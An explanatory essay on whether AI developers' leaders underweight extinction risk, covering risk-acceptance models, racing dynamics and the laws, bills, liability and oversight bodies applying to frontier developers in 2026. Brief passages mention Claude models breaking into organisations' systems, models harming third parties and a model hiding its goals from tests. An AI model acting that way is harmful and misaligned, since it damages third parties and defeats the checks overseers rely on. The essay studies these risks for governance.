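Researchers could test the other explanation by studying how leaders respond when what they stand to lose changes. If leaders have been counting on others to bear the loss, making them personally responsible should lead to more caution, even if they face the same competition. If they already expect to lose everything in a disaster, the change should make little difference. Akey and Appel made this kind of comparison for polluters, but no one appears to have done so for AI developers.

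Evaluators inside the companies might learn more than outsiders can. They could see which safety steps staff skip, and whether staff cite a rival's release date among their reasons at the time.

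## What if the catastrophe would kill the decision-makers too?

Diamond's argument is about leaders who escape the harm they do to others. It seems to fail for human extinction, the largest risk, because a chief executive whose AI killed everyone would die too.

Leaders who want to live have a strong reason to avoid extinction, so the objection is partly right. But their own death would be only one of about eight billion, so they can give it full weight and still underweight the total harm. They may also gain more than other people if the technology works, or expect a rival to take the same risk if they don't. And nobody now alive would bear the loss to later generations. The physicists behind the 1945 atomic test and the chief executive who died aboard the Titan submersible all went ahead despite being fully exposed to the risk themselves.

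### One death among eight billion

Suppose a founder could spend $100 million on a safety measure that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. On average, it would save 8,000 of the people now alive, at $12,500 each, which is very cheap. But a founder who valued their own life at $10 billion, and cared about nobody else's, would see a benefit of only $10,000 and refuse to pay.

The same founder would spend $100 million to cut the risk by ten percentage points, because that reduction would be worth $1 billion to them. Like the judgment-proof chemical company, the founder neglects only some precautions. Sharing the danger should stop a selfish person from ignoring a large risk that is cheap to fix, but it does much less to make them pay for expensive measures that each remove a little of the risk.

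Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, concluded that selfish people who value their own survival should still take bigger gambles with AI than would be right for humanity. Real founders also care about their families, and most probably care about strangers. That concern makes them careful, but a leader who was safe from the danger could have the same concern.

### The same death and a bigger prize

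Imagine a founder and a customer who each value the rest of their life at 100. If a new technology works, the customer's life improves by 5 and the founder's by 50. If it fails, both die. Someone who looks only at their own prospects accepts the gamble when

(1 − p) × G > p × 100

where p is the chance of disaster and G is the gain. The customer should accept a risk of up to 4.8 per cent, and the founder up to 33 per cent. At a risk of 20 per cent, the gamble is worth plus 20 to the founder and minus 16 to the customer.

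The founder's extra gain is less obvious. A billionaire can already buy almost anything, so another billion may add very little. Bostrom (2026) mentions in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people who take part in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory", but leaves the question outside the paper's scope. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström suspects that glory and ambition drive Anthropic's Dario Amodei more than money does. This is one critic's reading of an essay, so it is weak evidence about anyone's motives.

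### How much risk would be worth taking if everyone shared the gains?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones worked out how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. Everyone in his model shares the gains and the danger equally, so nobody is shielded.

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 per cent for every year it runs, with a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. The expected loss is 1 per cent of six years' consumption, or 6 per cent of one year's, so the first year is worth the risk. As people get richer, they value their lives more highly compared with further income, so they should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the expected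 loss would be 12 per cent from the start, and they should never run the AI.

How soon people should stop depends on how fast extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction and γ at 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and would have taken a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

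Jones made up the yearly risks for illustration. A second version of the model avoids them by calculating the largest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth taking. It also allows that AI could halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| What AI would bring | γ about 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10 per cent growth and longer lives | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
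| Unlimited income at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited income at once and longer lives | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, there is a limit to how much money can improve a life, so even unlimited income justifies little risk. Longer lives justify much more risk, because people are then accepting a chance of death in exchange for more years of life.

A leader who accepts a high risk is therefore not necessarily underweighting it. With γ at 2, someone who counts everyone equally and puts the chance of extinction at 25 per cent should go ahead if AI would double lifespans, but refuse if it would only make people richer. Some AI leaders have given figures close to 25 per cent for the chance of disaster. But nothing in the table with γ at 2 or 3 would justify a risk of 70 per cent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that one OpenAI researcher expects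 that level of risk within three years without regulation or a slowdown.

These limits are also too generous if waiting would make AI safer. Jones left that possibility out, and the table compares using AI now with never using it.

The model also gives a reason to doubt that founders gamble for the money. With γ at 2, an average American should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7 per cent in return for 10 per cent growth. Someone who spends 100 times as much should accept only about 1 in 7,000, because they have a far better life to lose and gain less from extra income. Selfish billionaires who wanted only what money can buy would therefore be among the most cautious people. Founders who press ahead probably want something else, think the risk is small, or expect a rival to go ahead without them.

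### What if waiting also costs lives?

Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if their death rate stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately would raise their life expectancy as long as

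(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

so they would gain on average at any risk below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom then considers waiting while researchers make the technology safer. If each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, people should launch, by his formula, when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Another year of research would then cut the risk by about two percentage points, a benefit roughly equal to the loss from ordinary deaths during the delay. If the risk started at 50 per cent, they should wait about nine years. In more detailed versions of the model, the best plan is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before the full launch.

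The answer varies with the person. On the same formula, someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13 per cent, while someone with ten years left should launch at 48 per cent. An old or ill leader is therefore partly shielded even from extinction, because they have less life to lose. Bostrom also points out that people who are comfortable now should prefer a later launch than poor or miserable people, which again suggests that rich founders should be patient.

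Häggström objects that most people would reject these odds outright. Bostrom gives this some support in his own paper, where he acknowledges that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once. In a version of the model that allows for such caution, the recommended waits are longer, but not dramatically so.

Häggström also complains that the paper does not mention consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. This is a serious problem for the comparison with surgery, because a patient chooses whether to have an operation, but here a few surgeons would be operating on everybody, including people who had refused. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that it is useful to work out what is at stake for people, regardless of who decides.

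### A disaster the rival might cause anyway

Fear of dying restrains a leader only if holding back would make death less likely. Suppose two companies are each about to launch a system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. A leader who is sure the rival will launch faces the same 20 per cent risk either way, and would only lose the prize by waiting.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) shows that in such a race the shared loss cancels out of the decision about when to launch, so a worse catastrophe does not make anyone wait. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Once there are enough companies, they keep racing even though each expects the outcome to do it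 more harm than good. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that this is because, if disaster comes, "whether they're in the market or not, they're affected anyway".

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two countries each choose between a pause and a race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both think the catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the prize, pausing is in each country's own interest. At somewhat lower stakes, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. The country that is behind may also race while the leading one pauses.

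The results differ mainly because a pause can achieve different things in the two situations studied. Tan studies a race already under way, in which the rival will continue whether or not the other side pauses. Roussel and colleagues study an earlier choice, when one country's restraint can still lower the risk for both. Real leaders may not know which situation they are in, and a leader who wrongly assumes the rival will never stop could cause a disaster both wanted to avoid.

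### People who are not born yet

Future generations, like the people who inherit Diamond's logged hillsides, have no say in today's risks. If 100 million people would otherwise be born each year for the next 1,000 years, extinction would prevent 100 billion lives. The eight billion people alive today would bear about 7 per cent of the loss, so in this sense the whole present generation is shielded from most of it.

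This reply depends on the ethical claim that someone who never exists has lost something, which many people reject. Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people who are already alive. He defends this approach only as one part of a more complicated view, and in 2003 he argued that very long delays could be right if future people count and waiting makes extinction less likely. One critic in the online discussion pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If they had, people now alive might never have been born.

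Giving more weight to future people can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. In Jones's model, with γ at 2 and unlimited income on offer, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. But if AI would also halve the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too. This second result is much less persuasive if people can wait, because later generations would lose very little from a 50-year delay and could have the longer lives without such an enormous risk.

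The worldwide majority that Häggström wants would not fully solve the problem, because only living people could vote. Leaders are not the only people who neglect future generations. A participant in the online discussion cites a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

People alive today may also be neglecting their own interests. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. In most of the scenarios he considered, this would justify spending at least 1 per cent of national income every year on reducing the risk from AI, even if the interests of future generations were given no weight.

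Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, offer one explanation of why people might spend too little on preventing extinction. Someone who may die young can still invest for their children, but extinction would kill the children too. The more likely extinction seems, the less reason people have to invest in the future, including in efforts to prevent extinction. This is a theoretical result, and fear might lead real people to act instead.

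### Do bunkers make leaders bolder?

Leaders who wrongly believe they are protected will act like leaders who are. In the example with the founder and the customer, suppose the founder expects to have an even chance of surviving in a bunker. The founder's expected loss in a disaster falls from 100 to 50, and the risk of disaster they are willing to take rises from 33 to 50 per cent. If the bunker is useless, the founder will still take the extra risk, and will die with everyone else if the disaster happens.

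Some technology leaders have prepared for disaster. Harrison Dupré (2025), in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, once told colleagues, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI". Sam Altman said in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land he could fly to. Mark Zuckerberg has an underground space of about 5,000 square feet in Hawaii, which he calls a "little shelter". Stacy (2026), in *The Bunker Class*, reports that the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, speaking to The New Yorker, guessed that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some kind of hideaway.

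None of this reporting shows that a bunker changed a decision about AI. Gas masks and gold would be more useful in a war, a pandemic or a breakdown of order than against a superintelligence trying to kill people. Preparing for disaster may also be a sign of fear, which can make people careful. Researchers could test whether bunkers matter by comparing leaders' safety decisions before and after they bought one, but no one appears to have done so.

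### Extinction and smaller catastrophes

Diamond's original argument applies much better to a catastrophe that some people survive. If an engineered disease killed one person in ten, a founder with a remote estate and private doctors would be less likely to die than most people. Even a hostile superintelligence might leave some people alive, as Bostrom notes, and a leader who expects to be among them is shielded in the ordinary sense.

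The argument that leaders underweight extinction risk has to rest on the other lives they don't count, the prizes they hope to win and what they expect their rivals to do. Personal penalties would add little to the fear of death, but Tan argues that liability could still help, because the same failure could cause either a survivable accident or human extinction, and nobody launching an unsafe system can be sure which. In Tan's model, however, the penalty has to be twice the loss each competitor would suffer from ruin, which no company could pay. Tan also proposes making the winner share the prize with the losers, so that coming second is no longer a disaster in itself.

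## Which accountability mechanisms now apply to AI developers?

As of December 2026, a California law and a European Union law impose safety duties specifically on developers of the most powerful AI models. California's law requires them to publish safety plans and follow them. The EU's law also lets officials test models and order changes. California's largest fine for a single violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue, and the EU's equals about eleven days. The Trump administration has also held back new models, although Congress has never passed a law for that purpose. Stronger bills are pending in Congress.

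### Two laws in force and two that start in January

California's *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of any risks they find in models they use internally.

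The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. But the developer decides what to promise in that framework. It can also weaken the framework later, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause, provided it publishes the change and its reasons. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

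AI developers' incident reports resemble the ones pilots send to NASA, since California keeps them out of public records and publishes only anonymous summaries. But pilots report partly because doing so protects them from punishment, whereas AI developers report because they may be fined if they don't. This gives developers less reason to look for incidents nobody else has noticed.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, concludes that California still needs better ways to check companies' claims and to make sure it learns of serious incidents. AI companies and regulators both want people who can do this work. Of the report's 13 writers, one has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

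The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, get access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU amended the Act in July and postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, but left these powers in place.

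The EU AI Office may have too few people to use its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. The amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They also created an office that can write more detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI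 Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Assess and reduce serious risks; give officials access | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
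| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Similar to California's, with a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million |

### How large are the fines?

By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at roughly $67 billion a year, or $127,000 a minute. At that rate, California's maximum fine would equal about eight minutes of revenue, and an EU fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue would be about $2 billion.

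Suppose a test that Anthropic had promised to run would delay a new model by a week and reduce that week's revenue by 1 per cent, or about $13 million. If it skipped the test, California could fine it $1 million. Considering only the fine, Anthropic would make more money by skipping the test, even if the state was certain to find out. The EU's maximum fine is large enough that running the test would make financial sense if the company saw even a 1 in 150 chance of paying it.

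This comparison leaves out some important factors. A company that skipped several tests might commit several violations, and a public finding that it had broken its safety promises could drive away customers. Regulators, however, rarely impose the maximum fine. California's fines alone are still too small to make a large developer take an expensive precaution.

### Approval without a licensing law

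The US government has also begun to decide when companies may release their models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI that included a clause stating that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch about 12 days later.

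The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes this history and argues that the system is "voluntary" in name only. The group often opposes the administration but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

Like a nuclear licence, this kind of control can stop a dangerous product before it hurts anyone. The nuclear regulator has published rules, but the administration did not publish the AI framework it finished in August, so outsiders can't tell whether officials held back a model because of a danger or a political quarrel. Members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department to explain its legal authority and technical evaluations, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026).

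Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

### Three bills and one chief executive's plan

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who does the checking.

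Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on private inspectors. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the July version, under which the government would license these inspectors as "independent verification organizations". A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would have to hire one and give it access to unredacted records at any time. The inspector would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

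A company that defied such an order could owe $10 million a day for each violation, which is about 5 per cent of Anthropic's daily revenue. Wilful violations would also be a crime, and an executive might fear prosecution more than the fine.

Like INPO, which nuclear plant owners created to inspect one another, the plan uses outside experts backed by a government regulator. But an AI developer would choose its own inspector, who would have a reason to be lenient in order to keep the customer. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors. For some plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the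 plants reduced their pollution. Congress could copy this arrangement for AI. The July bill would instead have a government watchdog report each year on whether the inspectors were independent of the industry.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced in December, is closest to nuclear licensing because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The Act would also rely on independent verifiers, so it could have the same problem with leniency.

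The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require people to oversee AI that does AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals, but most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after passage, or in July 2028 if Congress passed it on January 1, 2027. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, though.

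The bill's three sponsors include one Republican, Celeste Maloy. Sara Jacobs, one of the Democrats, said it would mean Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Nuclear power offers a precedent for putting inspectors inside a company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own inspectors at plants since the late 1970s. They see more than a visitor would, but they can still miss problems. The Peach Bottom plant had resident inspectors while its operators were sleeping on duty, and the NRC learned of it from a tip.

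Amodei's November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also calls for evaluators inside the leading companies. It would require risk assessments, let the government block risky training, and add a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. A month earlier, Politico published the draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

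David Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. If the worry is that heavy paperwork would crush start-ups, spending thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act largely address it, since the strictest duties would apply only to companies that spend billions of dollars. Capture can also happen later, when inspectors come to depend on a company for access or hope to work there. This is a real danger, as the NRC's critics have long complained, but it is a reason to appoint and pay inspectors independently rather than to have no inspectors.

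### Strict liability and the limits of insurance

Under strict liability, the organisations whose systems Claude models broke into in 2026 could claim damages without proving negligence. The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In October 2026, a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

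From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised law on defective products that covers software, including AI. Victims don't have to prove negligence, but they must show that the product was defective, and they can't claim for purely financial losses.

Liability probably helped to reduce oil spills after 1990. It may also reduce break-ins by AI models, which are common enough for companies to learn from and small enough for them to pay for. Liability has a gap in defence, however. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), legal protections written for traditional military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail, even if the companies should have anticipated the risk.

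Because nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts add punitive damages when a model causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe. These damages would be for the disaster that the developer risked.

For example, suppose a model has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an accident that does $100 million of damage, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that does $10 trillion. The expected loss from the disaster is $10 billion. To make the developer account for all of it, a court would have to add $100 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, because that accident has only a 1 in 10 chance of happening. That is 1,000 times the actual harm, and the US Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages should rarely reach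 ten times the harm. The method also works only if the smaller accident happens first, and few companies could pay the damages.

Weil would therefore require developers to carry insurance, but that works only if somebody will sell it.

Insurers have been moving away from covering AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. A loss of $16 trillion, the estimated American cost of COVID-19, would be more than 50,000 times the reported $300 million.

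Insurers have reason to be cautious about AI, because one model's failure can cause losses at many businesses at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are unrelated, an insurer can expect to pay about $100 million every year and set its prices accordingly. If all the businesses use the same AI model, and it fails once a century on average, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year it fails. The average annual payout is the same, but a $10 billion payout could bankrupt the insurer.

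A law requiring insurance that nobody would sell would effectively ban the AI model. That might be the right result for a very dangerous system, but legislators should choose it openly. Alternatively, companies could pool the risk or the government could cover the largest losses, as in nuclear power. Government cover would restore some of the shielding that insurance was meant to remove.

### Can employees raise the alarm?

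Employees often know about a danger before inspectors do, but they can lose a lot by speaking up. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance there, refused to sign. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and released former staff from the agreements.

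SB 53 forbids contracts that stop employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents from reporting a serious danger to the authorities or to a responsible manager. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem might have to rely on weaker general protections. The danger must also be "specific and substantial", which would be hard to show about a model whose goals nobody fully understands.

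New York's final AI safety law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois's law includes some, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists them among the duties that begin in January.

These laws can help with ignorance by getting information to someone who can act on it, as NASA's reporting system did. They are less useful when the danger is already public. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives, but its leaders had been giving high estimates of the risk for years.

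### Have boards and trusts ever stopped anyone?

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI was then controlled by a nonprofit whose duty was to humanity rather than to investors, so the directors were formally free to act. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, so they had a lot to lose if it collapsed. Five days after the firing, Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

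The board had not explained its reasons well, and the dispute was more about trust than any particular danger. But the episode still shows that the right to fire a chief executive gives a board little power if staff and investors can move the company's business elsewhere.

State officials have constrained OpenAI more effectively. After discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company gave up a plan in May 2025 to end its nonprofit's control. The attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring that October, on conditions that included giving a safety committee at the nonprofit the power to halt a model's release. There is no public record of the committee using that power.

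There also appears to be no public case of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust overruling the company's managers. The trust may have influenced them in private, or the trust and the managers may never have strongly disagreed. The trust did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

### What could a citizens' jury decide?

Most of these mechanisms leave the decision to company leaders or officials. Luke Kemp would give ordinary people, chosen by lottery and advised by experts, a share in it. His proposal follows from his theory that contests for power reward ruthless people, since ruthlessness doesn't improve anyone's chances in a lottery. Jurors also have no position to protect once they finish serving. In a 2025 interview with The Guardian, he argued that a jury overseeing fossil-fuel companies would never have let them hide their research on the harm their products would do.

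The oil example is more persuasive than his claim about the atomic test, because oil executives profited from a danger that fell mainly on others, while the physicists shared the danger they created. A jury should make the most difference where leaders are shielded from a danger the public faces.

Citizens' assemblies have handled difficult subjects. Ireland's recommended legalising abortion, and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. But that was mainly a moral question, whereas a jury on AI would have to decide whether a company's tests could detect a model that was hiding its goals. METR and Anthropic disagree even about how much the existing tests prove. Jurors in medical lawsuits also have to choose between experts, so this difficulty doesn't rule out a jury, but it does give a lot of influence to whoever picks the experts.

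Speed is a more practical problem. France's climate assembly met over about nine months, while the government took 12 days to clear GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. A standing jury might reach a decision within the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests. It could also set general limits in advance, such as the highest risk that any company may impose on the public, and let inspectors test each model.

A jury in one country would have no power over developers in another. The best Chinese companies are only some months behind, so a 90-day delay could use up much of the American lead. But the same objection applies to any national licence or pause, and it is weaker if both countries would rather wait than race. A jury might well choose to wait. Hashim and colleagues report that a poll for Transformer found American voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

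American jurors might still neglect the danger to foreigners and future generations, who would have no seat on the jury.
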